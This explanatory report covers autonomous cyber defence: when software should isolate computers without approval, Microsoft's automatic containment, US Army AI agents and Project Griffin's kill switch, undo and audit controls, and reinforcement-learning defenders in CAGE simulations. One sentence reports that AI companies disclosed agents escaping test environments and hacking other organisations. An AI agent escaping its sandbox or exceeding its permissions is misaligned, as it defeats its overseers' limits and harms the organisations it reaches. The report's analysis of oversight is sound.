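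The base-rate problem also affects *p*. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) gives the example of an alert that raises the chance of a breach from 2% to about 38%. If the chance had been only 0.2% beforehand, the same alert would raise it to about 6%, which is high enough to justify isolating the laptop but far too low to justify isolating the flight server.

Finally, the formula holds only if the officer would take the same action against a real attack. A commander might rather tolerate an intruder overnight than ground the flights. Isolating the server does 200 units of harm even if the intruder is real, so no level of confidence justifies it unless the intruder would do more than 200 units of damage by morning.

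Hossain and Calboreanu allow for this in their own threshold by counting the cost of containment whether or not the attack is real. They compare containing an attack with only monitoring it, so their threshold is the cost of containment divided by the expected loss from a real attack. If containment costs $15 million and the expected loss is about $68 million, the threshold is 21.9%. If containment costs $35 million, it rises to 51.1%.

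These figures are only illustrative. The $15 million comes from the ransom that Caesars Entertainment, a casino company, reportedly paid after a 2023 attack, which is a poor estimate of the cost of isolating computers.

### Why the harm of a wrong action is hard to know

In a military network, *D* may be harder to estimate than *p*. The people who run a server know its hardware and software but may not know which missions rely on it. The supply office's administrators, for example, may not know about the airfield's fuel requests. The dependency may also run through several systems with different owners, none of whom can see all of it.

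Whether a machine should act on a server without approval can change overnight, because a server that nobody needs on a Sunday may be essential during a deployment. Secrecy makes this harder to judge, because the planners of a classified operation may not be able to tell the administrators of an unclassified network that the operation depends on it.

Even a small chance of an unknown dependency can change the decision. Suppose the administrators think that wrongly isolating a server would do 5 units of harm. With *L* = 50, the threshold is 9%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an important mission relies on the server, in which case isolating it would do 1,000 units of harm. The average harm rises to about 55 units and the threshold to 52%.

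Some designers avoid putting numbers on these costs. *Survivor* (2019), a research system that keeps a compromised service running while defenders respond, ranks the costs of responses with words such as "low" and "high" because its designers assumed that defenders would lack records of past intrusions and accurate values for their assets. Administrators can supply words more easily than numbers, but their ratings are open to bias, and someone must still assign a number to "high" before it can be used in the formula.

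The NSA's guidance recommends that organisations map dependencies, add mission context to their response procedures and keep a catalogue of security tools that staff can query during an incident. It also recommends that they start combining shared access rules with local ones on systems that are not tied to a mission. These steps help, but a catalogue of security tools won't show that a convoy needs a particular server tonight. Someone who knows the mission has to supply that information and keep it current.

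When defenders can't estimate *D*, they can still limit it by making an action temporary. Suppose the flight server's 200 units come from being offline for four hours at 50 units an hour. If the software automatically reconnects the server after 30 minutes, *D* falls to 25 and the threshold drops from 80% to 33%. But a real intruder also regains access after 30 minutes unless someone has confirmed the attack by then. Harm also doesn't always build up evenly, because a flight can miss its departure slot in the first five minutes.

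### Automatic containment in civilian networks

Most published figures on automatic containment come from civilian networks and from companies that sell the technology. Microsoft's version, automatic attack disruption, combines signals from computers, accounts, email and other sources into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and machines the attacker is using and contains them without waiting for approval.

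Microsoft says it keeps its detectors at 99% precision or higher for containment actions, meaning at least 99 of every 100 detections are real attacks. It bases the figure on data from customers' networks and classifies the detections using machine learning, correlation and expert review. New detectors first run in an audit mode, and Microsoft releases them gradually if they meet its standards.

Microsoft reports these figures itself and judges which of its own detections were correct. It also gives the percentage without the number of actions it is based on. Even at 99% accuracy, a large organisation with 1,000 automatic containments a year would have about ten wrongful ones.

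Microsoft also describes one case in detail. At QNET, a direct-selling company, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after first detecting an attack:

| Time since first detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Two detectors flag suspicious activity |
| 102 seconds | Defender chooses to isolate the computer |
| 116 seconds | The isolation playbook starts |
| 128 seconds | The isolation is complete |

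Assessing the alerts took most of the time, and the isolation took only 12 seconds. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity on the computer. But vendors are likely to publish their successes, so one case does not show how the product usually performs. The measured time also starts at the first detection, and part of Microsoft's timeline indicates that the malicious file was opened before then.

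Microsoft limits the damage automatic isolation could do by restricting it to ordinary workstations, ending it after a set time and keeping the computer connected to essential security services. Staff can also end it early. According to trackr.live, full isolation does not cover servers, domain controllers (a type of directory server) or critical assets, although Defender can still apply narrower containment to them.

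The 99% standard is much stricter than the 2% threshold in the laptop example. Under the formula, it makes sense only if a wrongful isolation does 99 times as much harm as waiting for approval. Microsoft probably has other reasons for setting it so high. It has to choose one standard for many organisations without knowing how much harm a wrongful isolation or a delay would do to each, and a few well-publicised mistakes could lead customers to turn the feature off.

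A different Microsoft detector, based on language models, shows how hard that standard is to reach. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts. They judged 80.1% of them correct, and 72.9% of those about an intruder's initial access. Many of the errors involved harmless administrative work that resembled an attack. The alerts went to people, but if software had isolated a computer for each one, about one isolation in five would have been wrong.

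A threshold also cannot separate stronger judgements from weaker ones if the software reports the same confidence every time. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained several versions of a small language model to review alerts from a simulated network. Every version reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because all the training examples had used that figure.

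### When the defence causes the outage

Defensive measures can do serious harm even when people are in charge. In September 2023, the casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay attackers a ransom. It shut down its own servers to contain the attack, and reservations, digital room keys and slot machines stopped working. Hossain and Calboreanu put the losses at over $100 million and attribute them to the shutdown, although the attack might have caused some of them even without it.

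The best-known outage caused by a security tool began on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the sensor it runs on customers' computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

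The update supplied new detection data and did not isolate or contain anything. But an automated defence may need similarly deep access to every computer on a network. If it makes the same mistake on all of them at once, it may also disable the connection staff would use to undo the mistake.

Patching has caused trouble more recently. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the NSA uses for classified communications went offline. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), gives two official descriptions of the cause. The NSA said the outage happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed it to patching after an October alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said some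 systems did "not come back up" as expected.

The two descriptions are compatible because staff could have installed the patches during planned maintenance. Neither mentions software installing patches without approval, so the outage is evidence about the risks of patching, not about autonomous agents.

Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that some patches for flaws found by AI were causing system failures. Banks, like the NSA, linked their outages to such patches, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. JPMorgan Chase was less specific in public, blaming a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, former security officials warned DiMolfetta (2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

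Deciding whether to patch immediately or test first is like deciding whether to isolate a computer. The flaw is usually real, but it is uncertain whether someone will exploit it during testing and whether an untested patch will break something. Suppose an attack during a week of testing has a 5% chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of damage. Waiting would then lead to 50 units of damage on average. If an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that does 500 units of damage, patching immediately would lead to an average of only 10 units.

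Attackers' use of AI can strengthen the case for acting quickly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. A published patch may therefore help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it yet.

Defenders can reduce the risk by patching a small group of machines first, then the rest if those keep working. This would have limited the CrowdStrike crash, because the faulty update failed almost immediately. It might not have prevented the Microsoft outage of 11 November 2026, which the company traced in part to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing that summer.

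## What are armed forces putting on their networks now?

By December 2026, the US Army was using AI every day to find intruders on its networks and describe them to soldiers. It had also let AI agents work on its part of the DODIN while people watched, and had chosen two companies to build a prototype that could isolate computers and block traffic. The table lists the main American projects, starting with those furthest along.

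| Project | Stage | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Nimbus with NimbusAI (Army) | In use | Finds and summarises threats; soldiers choose the response |
| Task Force Lexington's agents (Army) | On the network, with people overseeing them | Do narrow jobs, such as examining computers for signs of an intruder |
| Panoptic Junction (Army) | Pilot since 2025 | Detects threats; the Army wants it to respond to them too |
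| Next Generation Command and Control (Army) | Field testing | Has automatically quarantined a suspicious application |
| Project Griffin (Army) | Pilot; companies chosen in October 2026 | Would isolate computers, block traffic and patch flaws |
| AI-written response rules (DISA) | Plan | Would write rules for people to approve, and later put some into effect at once |

### Tools in daily use

The U.S. Army has added two AI tools to Gabriel Nimbus, the platform that holds its defensive data. NimbusAI looks for threats in the data, and GuardianGPT is a chat interface that lets soldiers search it in ordinary language. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, told the Army's news service that soldiers no longer have to dig for a threat and instead start from one the software has identified and decide how to intercept it.

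In the supply-office example, NimbusAI would link the records and raise the alarm, and a soldier would decide whether to isolate SUP-14. Because a soldier checks each alarm, missed attacks are a bigger worry than false alarms. Language models have struggled to find intruders in raw logs, so a unit that only assesses the threats NimbusAI flags may miss the same attacks the software does. The Army's account gives no figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

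In another use Roman describes, a task force applied AI tools to DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. The tools found hidden servers that an enemy was using to control malicious software, and the analysis took minutes instead of days. Cyber Protection Teams are also adding AI to their training. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes an exercise in protecting the networks that support deployments, supplies and medical care.

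All of these tools leave the response to people. The Army has described one case of automatic containment, in which people supervised the tools but did not approve the action first. It happened during testing of Next Generation Command and Control, a battlefield platform that combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. An Army officer told reporters that monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

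Axios does not report what the investigators concluded or how long the quarantine lasted, so the tools may have stopped an attack or blocked a working application that soldiers needed. They may also have followed a simple rule instead of using AI.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build AI agents for its own staff. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed the group in August, when it had about eight to ten members. They took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*.

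The task force treats each agent much like a new recruit:

1. The agent gets a human work role, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder).
2. It trains to the same standard as a person in that role and has a job qualification record.
3. It practises in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot affect the real network.
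4. It goes on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it retrains.
5. Over time, the task force lets it work on the Army's part of the DODIN and loosens the limits on what it may do.

Narrow roles can limit the damage from an agent's mistake. An agent working as a host analyst needs to read a computer's records but not to change a firewall, so the Army could deny it access to the firewall. This would protect the network better than telling the agent to leave the firewall alone, because it may misread or fail to follow the instruction. Eubank said the agents are "only allowed to do so much", but did not explain how the command enforces the limits.

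The comparison with recruits has limits. Two copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistake on every computer they examine, whereas two human analysts with the same training will often make different mistakes. People also rarely forget an old attack when they learn to recognise a new one, but retraining an agent can change how it handles tasks it used to do well, so its old tests may need to be repeated after each correction.

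The number of agents at work is unclear. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* quotes Eubank as saying in August that the command had an "agentic red team", which plays the attacker in exercises, and 17 "agentic mission elements". DefenseScoop reported that mission elements searched the DODIN every day, but it is unclear from its report whether the 17 included elements from Cyber Protection Teams. Neither report gives the number of agents or people in an element.

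The task force has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable models from the leading AI companies, because of cost and worries about how little governance AI has. The chief AI officer of its parent organisation, US Cyber Command, instead wants to use the strongest models available, whatever their vendor or country of origin, and is building infrastructure that can swap one for another, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Swapping makes it easier to keep up with new models, but a new model may behave differently in the same role, so an agent that changed models would need to qualify again.

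The Army has moved faster than it planned. In July 2025, Roman described an Army roadmap in which semi-autonomous agents would arrive by 2033. By April 2026, Eubank said that AI advances the command had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The command also planned to test new tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days before buying them. These trials can show whether a tool works with the Army's equipment, but a 30-day trial may miss a major deployment, when normal activity changes most and wrongful containment would do the most harm.

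### Who decides what the agents may do alone

A governance board within Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. The board is probably the AI Governance Board that Roman described in 2025, whose first job was to oversee an automated document reviewer.

Deciding task by task makes sense because one agent may do both harmless and risky work. The board could let an agent summarise the night's alerts unsupervised long before letting it disable an account. But neither Ceder nor Roman reports the board's criteria, such as how many correct results it requires or what error rate it accepts. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the board gives an agent more freedom because it did well in testing or only because it ran for a few weeks without visible trouble.

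In October 2026, Eubank told an Army conference that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Taken strictly, this means a human approves each action. But in August, Eubank had said that people were "in and on the loop", which would include human supervision. Ceder reports that personnel watch agents perform routine tasks and that each team of agents checks in with a human team daily, which is very different from approving every action. These descriptions would be consistent if the agents mostly read data and asked permission before changing anything, but it is unclear from the published remarks whether they do.

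Lawrence reported that Eubank also said none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework" for using them. The subject was sensitive because leading AI companies had recently disclosed that their own agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations.

A clean record is reassuring only if the agents have done a lot of work. If they strayed on 1% of tasks, they would have a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without straying, and a 5% chance of completing 300. Lawrence's report doesn't give the number of tasks or define straying. An agent that stayed within its permissions but drew the wrong conclusion about a server might not count as having strayed. People also watched the agents closely, so the record is weaker evidence of how they would behave alone.

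Eubank said that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so the agent would be about 65 times faster. If a person then needed ten days to check the results, the whole job would take 12 days and be about 11 times faster. Ceder's report does not describe the task or the quality of the result, or specify whether the two days included checking. The claim is plausible for sifting large amounts of data, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can judge if a server is safe to disconnect, because that depends on information that may not be in the data.

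Other commands may soon use the same technology. Lawrence reports that the task force is sharing its tools with organisations such as DCDC, which directs the defence of the whole DODIN. An agent that qualified on the Army's network would then have to work with other services' equipment and practices, so its Army record would only partly predict how well it performed there.

### Project Griffin and IRON

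Project Griffin would give software more direct control over the network. It grew out of a 2026 Army wargame with technology companies. Brandon Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three lines of work, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. One is Griffin, another would let Panoptic Junction act on the threats it finds, and the last would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors.

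The Army's request to industry, summarised in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, describes a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. In the supply office, it might work like this:

1. The Army's sensors and security tools send IRON alerts about the odd login, the opened files and the transfer abroad.
2. IRON examines the context and estimates whether the alerts point to a real attack or a false positive.
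3. If the activity meets the thresholds that administrators have set, IRON chooses a response that its policies allow.
4. IRON sends the command to a policy enforcement point, such as Microsoft Defender, which isolates SUP-14.
5. IRON creates a service ticket recording the action and updates it as the case develops.

DefenseScoop reports that IRON's commands will at first cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. Pugh has described the goal as agents that respond alongside a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

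The Army published the request around 20 August 2026 and asked for proposals by 27 August. It received more than 100 and narrowed the field to ten companies, then two. In late October it announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an American technology contractor, for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

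That is a small sum for a network as large as the Army's, and an executive at World Wide Technology called the company's part a prototype. The company is working with Crogl to connect AI agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. The executive said the company was also doing similar work for the US Air Force, but gave no details.

Running costs may affect how widely the Army can use IRON. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned companies not to offer a pilot that "looks great" but becomes expensive later because of token charges. A language model that investigates every alert uses more tokens as alerts increase, so an attacker could raise the Army's costs by triggering alerts.

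### What IRON's controls would prevent

The Army wants several controls on IRON, each of which would protect against only some mistakes. The companies have not yet published test results for any of these controls.

**Confidence thresholds** limit action on weak evidence. For example, administrators could allow IRON to impose a temporary firewall block at 60% confidence but require 95% for isolating a server. Even well-calibrated thresholds would not protect the airfield's fuel requests, because the intruder on the file server is real. The Army has asked for IRON to analyse context, but it is unclear from the published summary whether that context includes the missions that depend on a server.

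Administrators in the Army and the Pentagon would be able to adjust the thresholds by hand, lowering them during a major attack or raising them if IRON made too many mistakes. But someone might lower a threshold in a crisis and forget to restore it. The Army is also considering a "risk continuum" policy for allowing agents more autonomy, especially in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

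A fixed set of commands would keep IRON from inventing new kinds of action. For example, if no command deleted files, IRON could not delete any through its enforcement points. But a permitted command can still affect the wrong system.

The enforcement points might add some protection by blocking dangerous commands. For example, Microsoft excludes servers from Defender's own automatic isolation. The Army would need to check whether Defender applied the same limits to commands from IRON, because an enforcement point may treat those commands as if an administrator had sent them.

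The **master kill switch** must stop pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds. It would be most useful against a mistake that spreads. If a faulty rule led IRON to isolate one computer every two seconds, and the watch officer took five minutes to notice and press the switch, IRON would already have isolated 150 computers, but the switch would stop it from isolating more. The switch would be too late for the first computer, because isolation takes only seconds. Lower-level actions, such as temporary firewall blocks, might continue after the switch is pressed, depending on how the Army defines the levels.

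The **undo function** would reverse the commands that IRON had sent. In the same example, it could reconnect the 150 computers much faster than technicians could one by one. It could not restore unsaved work and might not be able to reverse a bad patch. It would also need a working connection to the enforcement points, and IRON could cut that connection by mistake.

Undoing an action is also risky, because an officer under pressure from angry users might reconnect all 150 computers at once, including the one that an intruder had compromised.

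The **audit trail** would show people what to undo after a mistake and help them find rules that repeatedly go wrong, though it would not prevent the mistake itself. According to the summary of the Army's request, IRON must record every action it takes. It is less clear whether it must also record the alerts it dismisses. Without those records, an attack that IRON wrongly dismissed would leave no ticket to review.

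Neither the published summary nor DefenseScoop's report mentions a cap on how many computers IRON may isolate within a given time. A cap would limit the damage IRON could do before someone noticed a problem and used the kill switch. With a cap of ten an hour, for example, IRON would have to stop after the tenth computer and alert an operator. But the same cap would slow its response to a real attack on hundreds of computers.

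### DISA's phased path

The Defense Information Systems Agency plans to move more slowly. Brian Hermann, its head of cyber acquisition, wants to automate 75–80% of what a defensive cyber operator does each day, MeriTalk reports. At first, AI would write response rules for people to review and approve. Later, as operators gained confidence, some rules would take effect immediately. Hermann said the department was not yet ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale.

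A person who approves a rule, rather than a single action, can be authorising thousands of later actions. Suppose the AI responds to the supply-office theft by writing a rule that disables any account sending more than 2 GB to a new foreign address at night. A reviewer could test the rule on the past three months of logs before switching it on. If it would have disabled the account that sends backups to a base in Germany, the reviewer could add an exception.

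In the later phase, the rule could take effect minutes after the theft. It might stop the intruder from using a second stolen account, but it might also stop the backups before anyone had checked the rule. DISA could reduce this risk by having software test each rule on old logs and by making new rules expire the next morning unless a person renewed them. Old logs would not reveal every problem, since a unit that deploys tomorrow may start sending data to an address it has never used.

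Hermann's 75–80% is an aim, and it refers to the amount of work, which is a poor measure of risk. Operators spend much of their day collecting records and sorting alerts, and software could take over most of that work while people still approved every isolation. But Hermann wants to go further. He argued that the department cannot rely only on automation that "has to have the man in the loop" when its adversaries are using AI. He does not expect to need fewer staff, because operators would move to harder problems.

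The two main obstacles in Hermann's account are security and accreditation. An attacker might poison or hijack the AI. Accreditation is the formal process by which the department accepts the risk of running a system. An accreditor can examine a playbook's steps in advance but not a rule that the AI has not yet written, so the department would have to accredit the process that produces the rules, including its tests and limits.

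In September 2026, Stanton warned that decades of delayed maintenance had left Pentagon networks in "potential peril" (*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, 2026). Old or poorly maintained systems are more likely to contain flaws that attackers can use, which strengthens the case for automatic defence, but they are also more likely to react badly to a sudden patch or disconnection.

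### Other armed forces

Outside the United States, the clearest examples are research projects. Canada's defence research agency helped test language models on security alerts, and a British programme has run experiments with defensive agents. Neither project shows whether those countries' forces let software act on their operational networks.

The American projects are also a poor guide to what Britain, other NATO members or their adversaries have deployed. Armed forces have good reason to keep their defences secret, since an attacker who knew the threshold for automatic isolation could try to stay below it. A defence ministry may also be able to introduce automatic containment without an announced AI programme, by buying a commercial product that already includes it, such as Microsoft Defender, and changing a setting.

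## How do defensive agents learn, and how well do they defend?

IRON and DISA's response rules would both rely on people to set limits in advance. Defence researchers have also spent about a decade on agents that learn for themselves when to isolate, restore or wait, mostly through reinforcement learning. The best defend simulated networks well, but Rice, Park and Kwasinski knew of none in production use when they wrote *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026).

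### Defence as a game of turns

Reinforcement learning treats network defence as a game in which the agent gets a score, called the reward, each turn. The simulator tracks the network's true state, such as which computers an intruder controls, but the agent sees only an observation, made up of alerts that may be false or missing. Mathematicians call this a partially observable Markov decision process.

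The agent's policy gives the probability of each action after a given observation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of:

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for this turn, *r*₂ is the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.99, a penalty 100 turns away counts for 37% of its full value. If *γ* is 0.97, it counts for only 5%, and the agent has little reason to prepare for an intruder who waits.

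The simulator also controls the attacker's actions, usually through a script with some random choices, and sometimes those of ordinary users. Without these users, an agent could win by switching everything off.

One widely used simulated network comes from a competition called CAGE Challenge 2. It has 13 computers: five office machines, three enterprise servers, one machine for the defenders and four operational computers, including a server that the attacker wants to disrupt. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, describe the rules. Each turn, the agent receives four bits of information about each computer and chooses one of 145 actions. It loses:

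- 0.1 points for each office computer the attacker controls that turn
- 1 point for each enterprise server the attacker controls, and 1 for the operational server
- 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server
- 1 point if the agent restores a computer from a clean copy

Suppose SUP-14 is one of the office machines, the file server is an enterprise server and the flight server is the operational target. The attacker moves first in each turn. A simplified episode might start like this:

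| Turn | Attacker | Agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes over SUP-14 | Watches | −0.1 |
| 2 | Finds the file server | Examines SUP-14 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Takes over the file server | Examines the file server | −1.1 |
| 4 | Finds the flight server | Restores the file server | −1.1 |
| 5 | Looks for a way back in | Puts a decoy on the file server | −0.1 |
| 6 | Attacks the decoy | Restores SUP-14 | −1.0 |

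The total is −3.5. If the agent had only watched from turn 4 onwards, it would still have scored −1.1 on that turn, because restoring the file server carries the same penalty as leaving it under the attacker's control for a turn. But the attacker could then have taken over the flight server on turn 5 (−2.1) and disrupted it on turn 6 (−12.1), bringing the total to −16.6. The benefit of restoring the file server appears only later, so training has to link the choice on turn 4 to the rewards on turns 5 and 6.

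The most common training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does this with two neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other predicts the score from that point on. After each batch of play, PPO compares the predictions with the actual scores. If restoring the file server led to a better score than predicted, the agent becomes slightly more likely to do it in similar situations. PPO limits how much one batch can change the policy, so that a lucky run does not overturn what the agent has already learned.

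Bates and colleagues trained each of their agents on this network for 2.5 million turns, or 25,000 episodes. An agent can make the same mistake thousands of times during training, so nobody trains one on a live military network.

### From a NATO design to a British programme

A NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 drew up an early reference architecture for an "autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent". The group expected that vehicles and other equipment would often be out of contact with human specialists in a war, so an agent on board would have to sense its surroundings, plan, act, cooperate with other agents and learn. The architecture was only a design, and researchers still needed somewhere to train and compare agents.

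A shared simulator, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), appeared in 2021. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, working through their joint defence research body, then used it for a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. The first two involved a small company network and the third a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023).

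*Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the winner of the first challenge trained two agents, each against a different scripted attacker, and a third to choose which of them to use. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this system lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 turns against the attacker that did the most damage. That is less than the penalty for one turn of disruption at the key server. The result was strong, but the test was narrow because the judges used the same two attackers that the agents had trained against.

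Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, funded a broader effort called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), which ran for four years until March 2025. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the work on agents, which cost more than £20 million, according to its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*.

By August 2024, the programme's researchers had reported that, in an early test, a learned agent beat rules written by an expert with more than ten years' experience in about half of cases. The agent also adapted quickly when the researchers added new defensive actions, whereas rewriting the rules would have taken too much work. In a simulation of a ship's control system, teams of agents won over 95% of the time even when they received only 75% of the alerts. However, the largest network that any of the programme's trained agents had successfully defended by then had about twenty computers.

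### Five agents on one network

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes CAGE Challenge 4, in which a team of five agents defends a larger military network. Four agents each guard a zone of up to 16 computers in two deployed military networks. The fifth guards three headquarters zones with up to 48 computers in total. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that none of the agents guards.

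Each agent receives alerts only from its own part of the network. Some alerts are false alarms, and some attacks trigger no alert. An agent can send the other agents one byte per turn, enough for a short coded warning. Restoring a computer takes five turns, removing malicious software takes three, and examining a computer or placing a decoy takes two. Over a 500-turn episode, the mission moves from planning to two operations, and the most important zone changes.

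The five agents share one score, which starts at zero and can only fall. They lose points when users cannot work or reach a service and when the attacker disrupts a system. Sharing a score discourages an agent from protecting its own zone by cutting off everyone else. It also makes learning harder, because an agent that did well can lose points for a mistake in another zone.

The table shows average scores against the competition's standard attacker. Dudman and Bull measured the first three, and Rice and colleagues measured the last two.

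| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO agents | −2,825 |
| KEEP | −191 |
| H-MARL Expert | −131 |

Researchers most often compare their own agents with KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP represents the network as a graph of linked computers, files and connections. H-MARL Expert has an upper policy that chooses a type of task and three lower policies that carry it out. Both agents lose only a small fraction of the points lost when the network is undefended.

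The difference between the two agents' scores is less informative than it looks, because the simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a computer, a penalty the published reward tables don't list. Rice and colleagues ran both agents on the same 100 episodes and found that this penalty accounted for about 40 of the 51 points between them.

Luck also affects the scores. The agents choose actions at random according to their policy's probabilities, so identical copies can score differently. Rice and colleagues saw differences of up to 14.9 points over 100 episodes. The top two entries on the competition's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart, so their order could easily have been chance. Scores vary even more between training runs. When the researchers corrected some faults in KEEP's training program and trained KEEP from scratch three times, its average scores ranged from −190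 to −317.

Changing the attacker had the largest effect. Rice and colleagues built an attacker that could take the same actions as the standard one but seized full control of computers faster and spent more of its time disrupting them. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843. A more destructive attacker would lower any defender's score, so these drops do not show that the agents had stopped working. But a score against one scripted attacker is a poor guide to the losses a military network would suffer against another.

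The audit also found that the simulator discards any new order to a busy agent without an error message, which is a problem for anyone who wants to put a supervisor over these agents. Rice and colleagues added a simple program that ordered restores whenever a computer was known to be compromised, and only 36% of its orders to H-MARL Expert's agents took effect. Holding each order until the agent was free improved the score by 316 points per episode against the harsher attacker. A real system could lose a watch officer's orders in the same way unless it queued them or reported the failures.

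### What the reward teaches

The reward balances the damage an intruder does against the harm a response causes, as does the formula for acting without approval. In CAGE 2, restoring a computer carries the same penalty as leaving an office machine in the attacker's hands for ten turns. An agent will learn to act on that trade-off whether or not a commander would agree with it.

Bates and colleagues tested whether simpler rewards would work better. They used CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan, a more abstract British simulator, and trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and network. They measured the average number of compromised computers, including any that the attacker took over and the agent recovered within the same turn, which ordinary scoring misses.

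These are the results for a chain of 50 computers in Yawning Titan:

| Reward each turn | Attacker always moves first | Order varies |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no computer is compromised | 0.9 | 27.0 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 0.9 | 18.0 |
| −1 per compromised computer | 12.5 | 32.4 |
| −1 per compromised computer, plus charges for actions | 10.1 | 31.4 |
| −1 only if all are compromised | 22.8 | 33.1 |

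Rewarding a clean network worked best. Penalising only total defeat worked worst, probably because an agent that avoids total defeat gets no further feedback on how to improve. The more detailed rewards gave constant feedback, but with them many agents settled for mediocre strategies.

Agents trained with each of the five rewards did much worse when the order of moves varied, which sometimes let the attacker move twice in a row. Even with the best reward, agents left an average of 18 of the 50 computers compromised. Real attackers don't take turns, so these results are more relevant to a military network. The best single agent trained with that reward kept the average below one, so a good strategy existed, but most training runs failed to find it.

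The results in CAGE 2 were closer. Agents rewarded for a clean network averaged 1.29 compromised computers, compared with 1.41 for the standard reward. They also kept the attacker mostly on office machines, which have the fewest privileges. But the attacker disrupted the key server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward, and the worst 5% of results were also worse. Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might solve this. As tested, the standard reward produced the safer agent for a network where flights depend on that server.

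Both groups of agents restored computers too often for a working office. Over 100 turns, those rewarded for a clean network restored a computer 66 times, usually an office machine. Agents with the standard reward did so 86 times, usually on an enterprise server. A real restore can destroy unsaved work and evidence. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) notes that CybORG under-represents user activity, so the simulation doesn't fully reflect how repeated restores would disrupt users.

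### Language models as defenders

A language model needs no training on the network it defends, because developers can describe the situation and the available actions in words. One British project gave GPT-4 such descriptions, and without special training it won 90% of games in the ship simulator and 100% in PrimAITE, another of the programme's simulators, according to Frazer-Nash. The agent could also explain its decisions. When the researchers altered the environment, its success depended on how relevant its existing knowledge was.

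*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly in CAGE 4. A team of five agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, averaged −2,547 against several kinds of attacker, while a team of five KEEP agents averaged −493. The test took the language models 78 minutes and the KEEP agents 45 seconds.

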